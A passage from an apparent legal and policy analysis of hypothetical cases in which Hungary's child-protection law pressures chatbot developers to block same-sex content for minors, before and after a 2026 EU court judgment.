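Suppose Hungary's Roundtable on the protection of minors had told a developer in 2024 to stop its chatbot from describing same-sex couples to anyone under 18. The demand would have had a clear basis in section 6/A, so the result would have depended largely on where the company was located.

Under the EU's rule against general and abstract obligations, a developer established in Ireland could probably have declined to comply and invited Hungary to use the procedure for individual cases.

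A company in Budapest had no such defence. It could have asked a Hungarian court to refer the matter to the Court of Justice, which was already considering the Commission's case. In the meantime, it could defensibly have withheld the material from users who had said they were under 18, with a notice naming the law. It should not have demanded identity papers from adults. It should also have kept giving minors advice about HIV, bullying and violence at home, even though section 6/A made no exception for such advice, and accepted any fine.

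This is the hardest of the four cases to decide. Complying in this limited way respects a law that voters and judges could still change, as both did in 2026. The argument against complying is that a 15-year-old who asked in 2021 whether he was normal needed an answer then. Someone who thinks that harm outweighs respect for an elected parliament would refuse the gate altogether, and a company with little to lose from Hungarian fines would have had a good reason to refuse too.

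### Case 4: Hungary demands the same gate after the judgment

The demand failed the first question once the Court of Justice ruled on 21 April 2026. EU law takes precedence over conflicting national law, so Hungarian officials could no longer rely on section 6/A, even though parliament did not rewrite it until October. A developer that had built the gate should have removed it immediately and told users.

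A cautious lawyer might have advised the company to wait for parliament to act, in case a local official fined the company anyway. Teenagers would then have faced another six months of refusals so that the company could avoid a fine it could expect to overturn.

The judgment did not stop a developer from keeping sexually explicit material from minors, as long as it treated gay and straight content alike. The company can check this by using a 15-year-old's account to request the same non-explicit romantic scene about a man and a woman, then about two men. If the chatbot writes the first and refuses the second, part of the old restriction is still in place.
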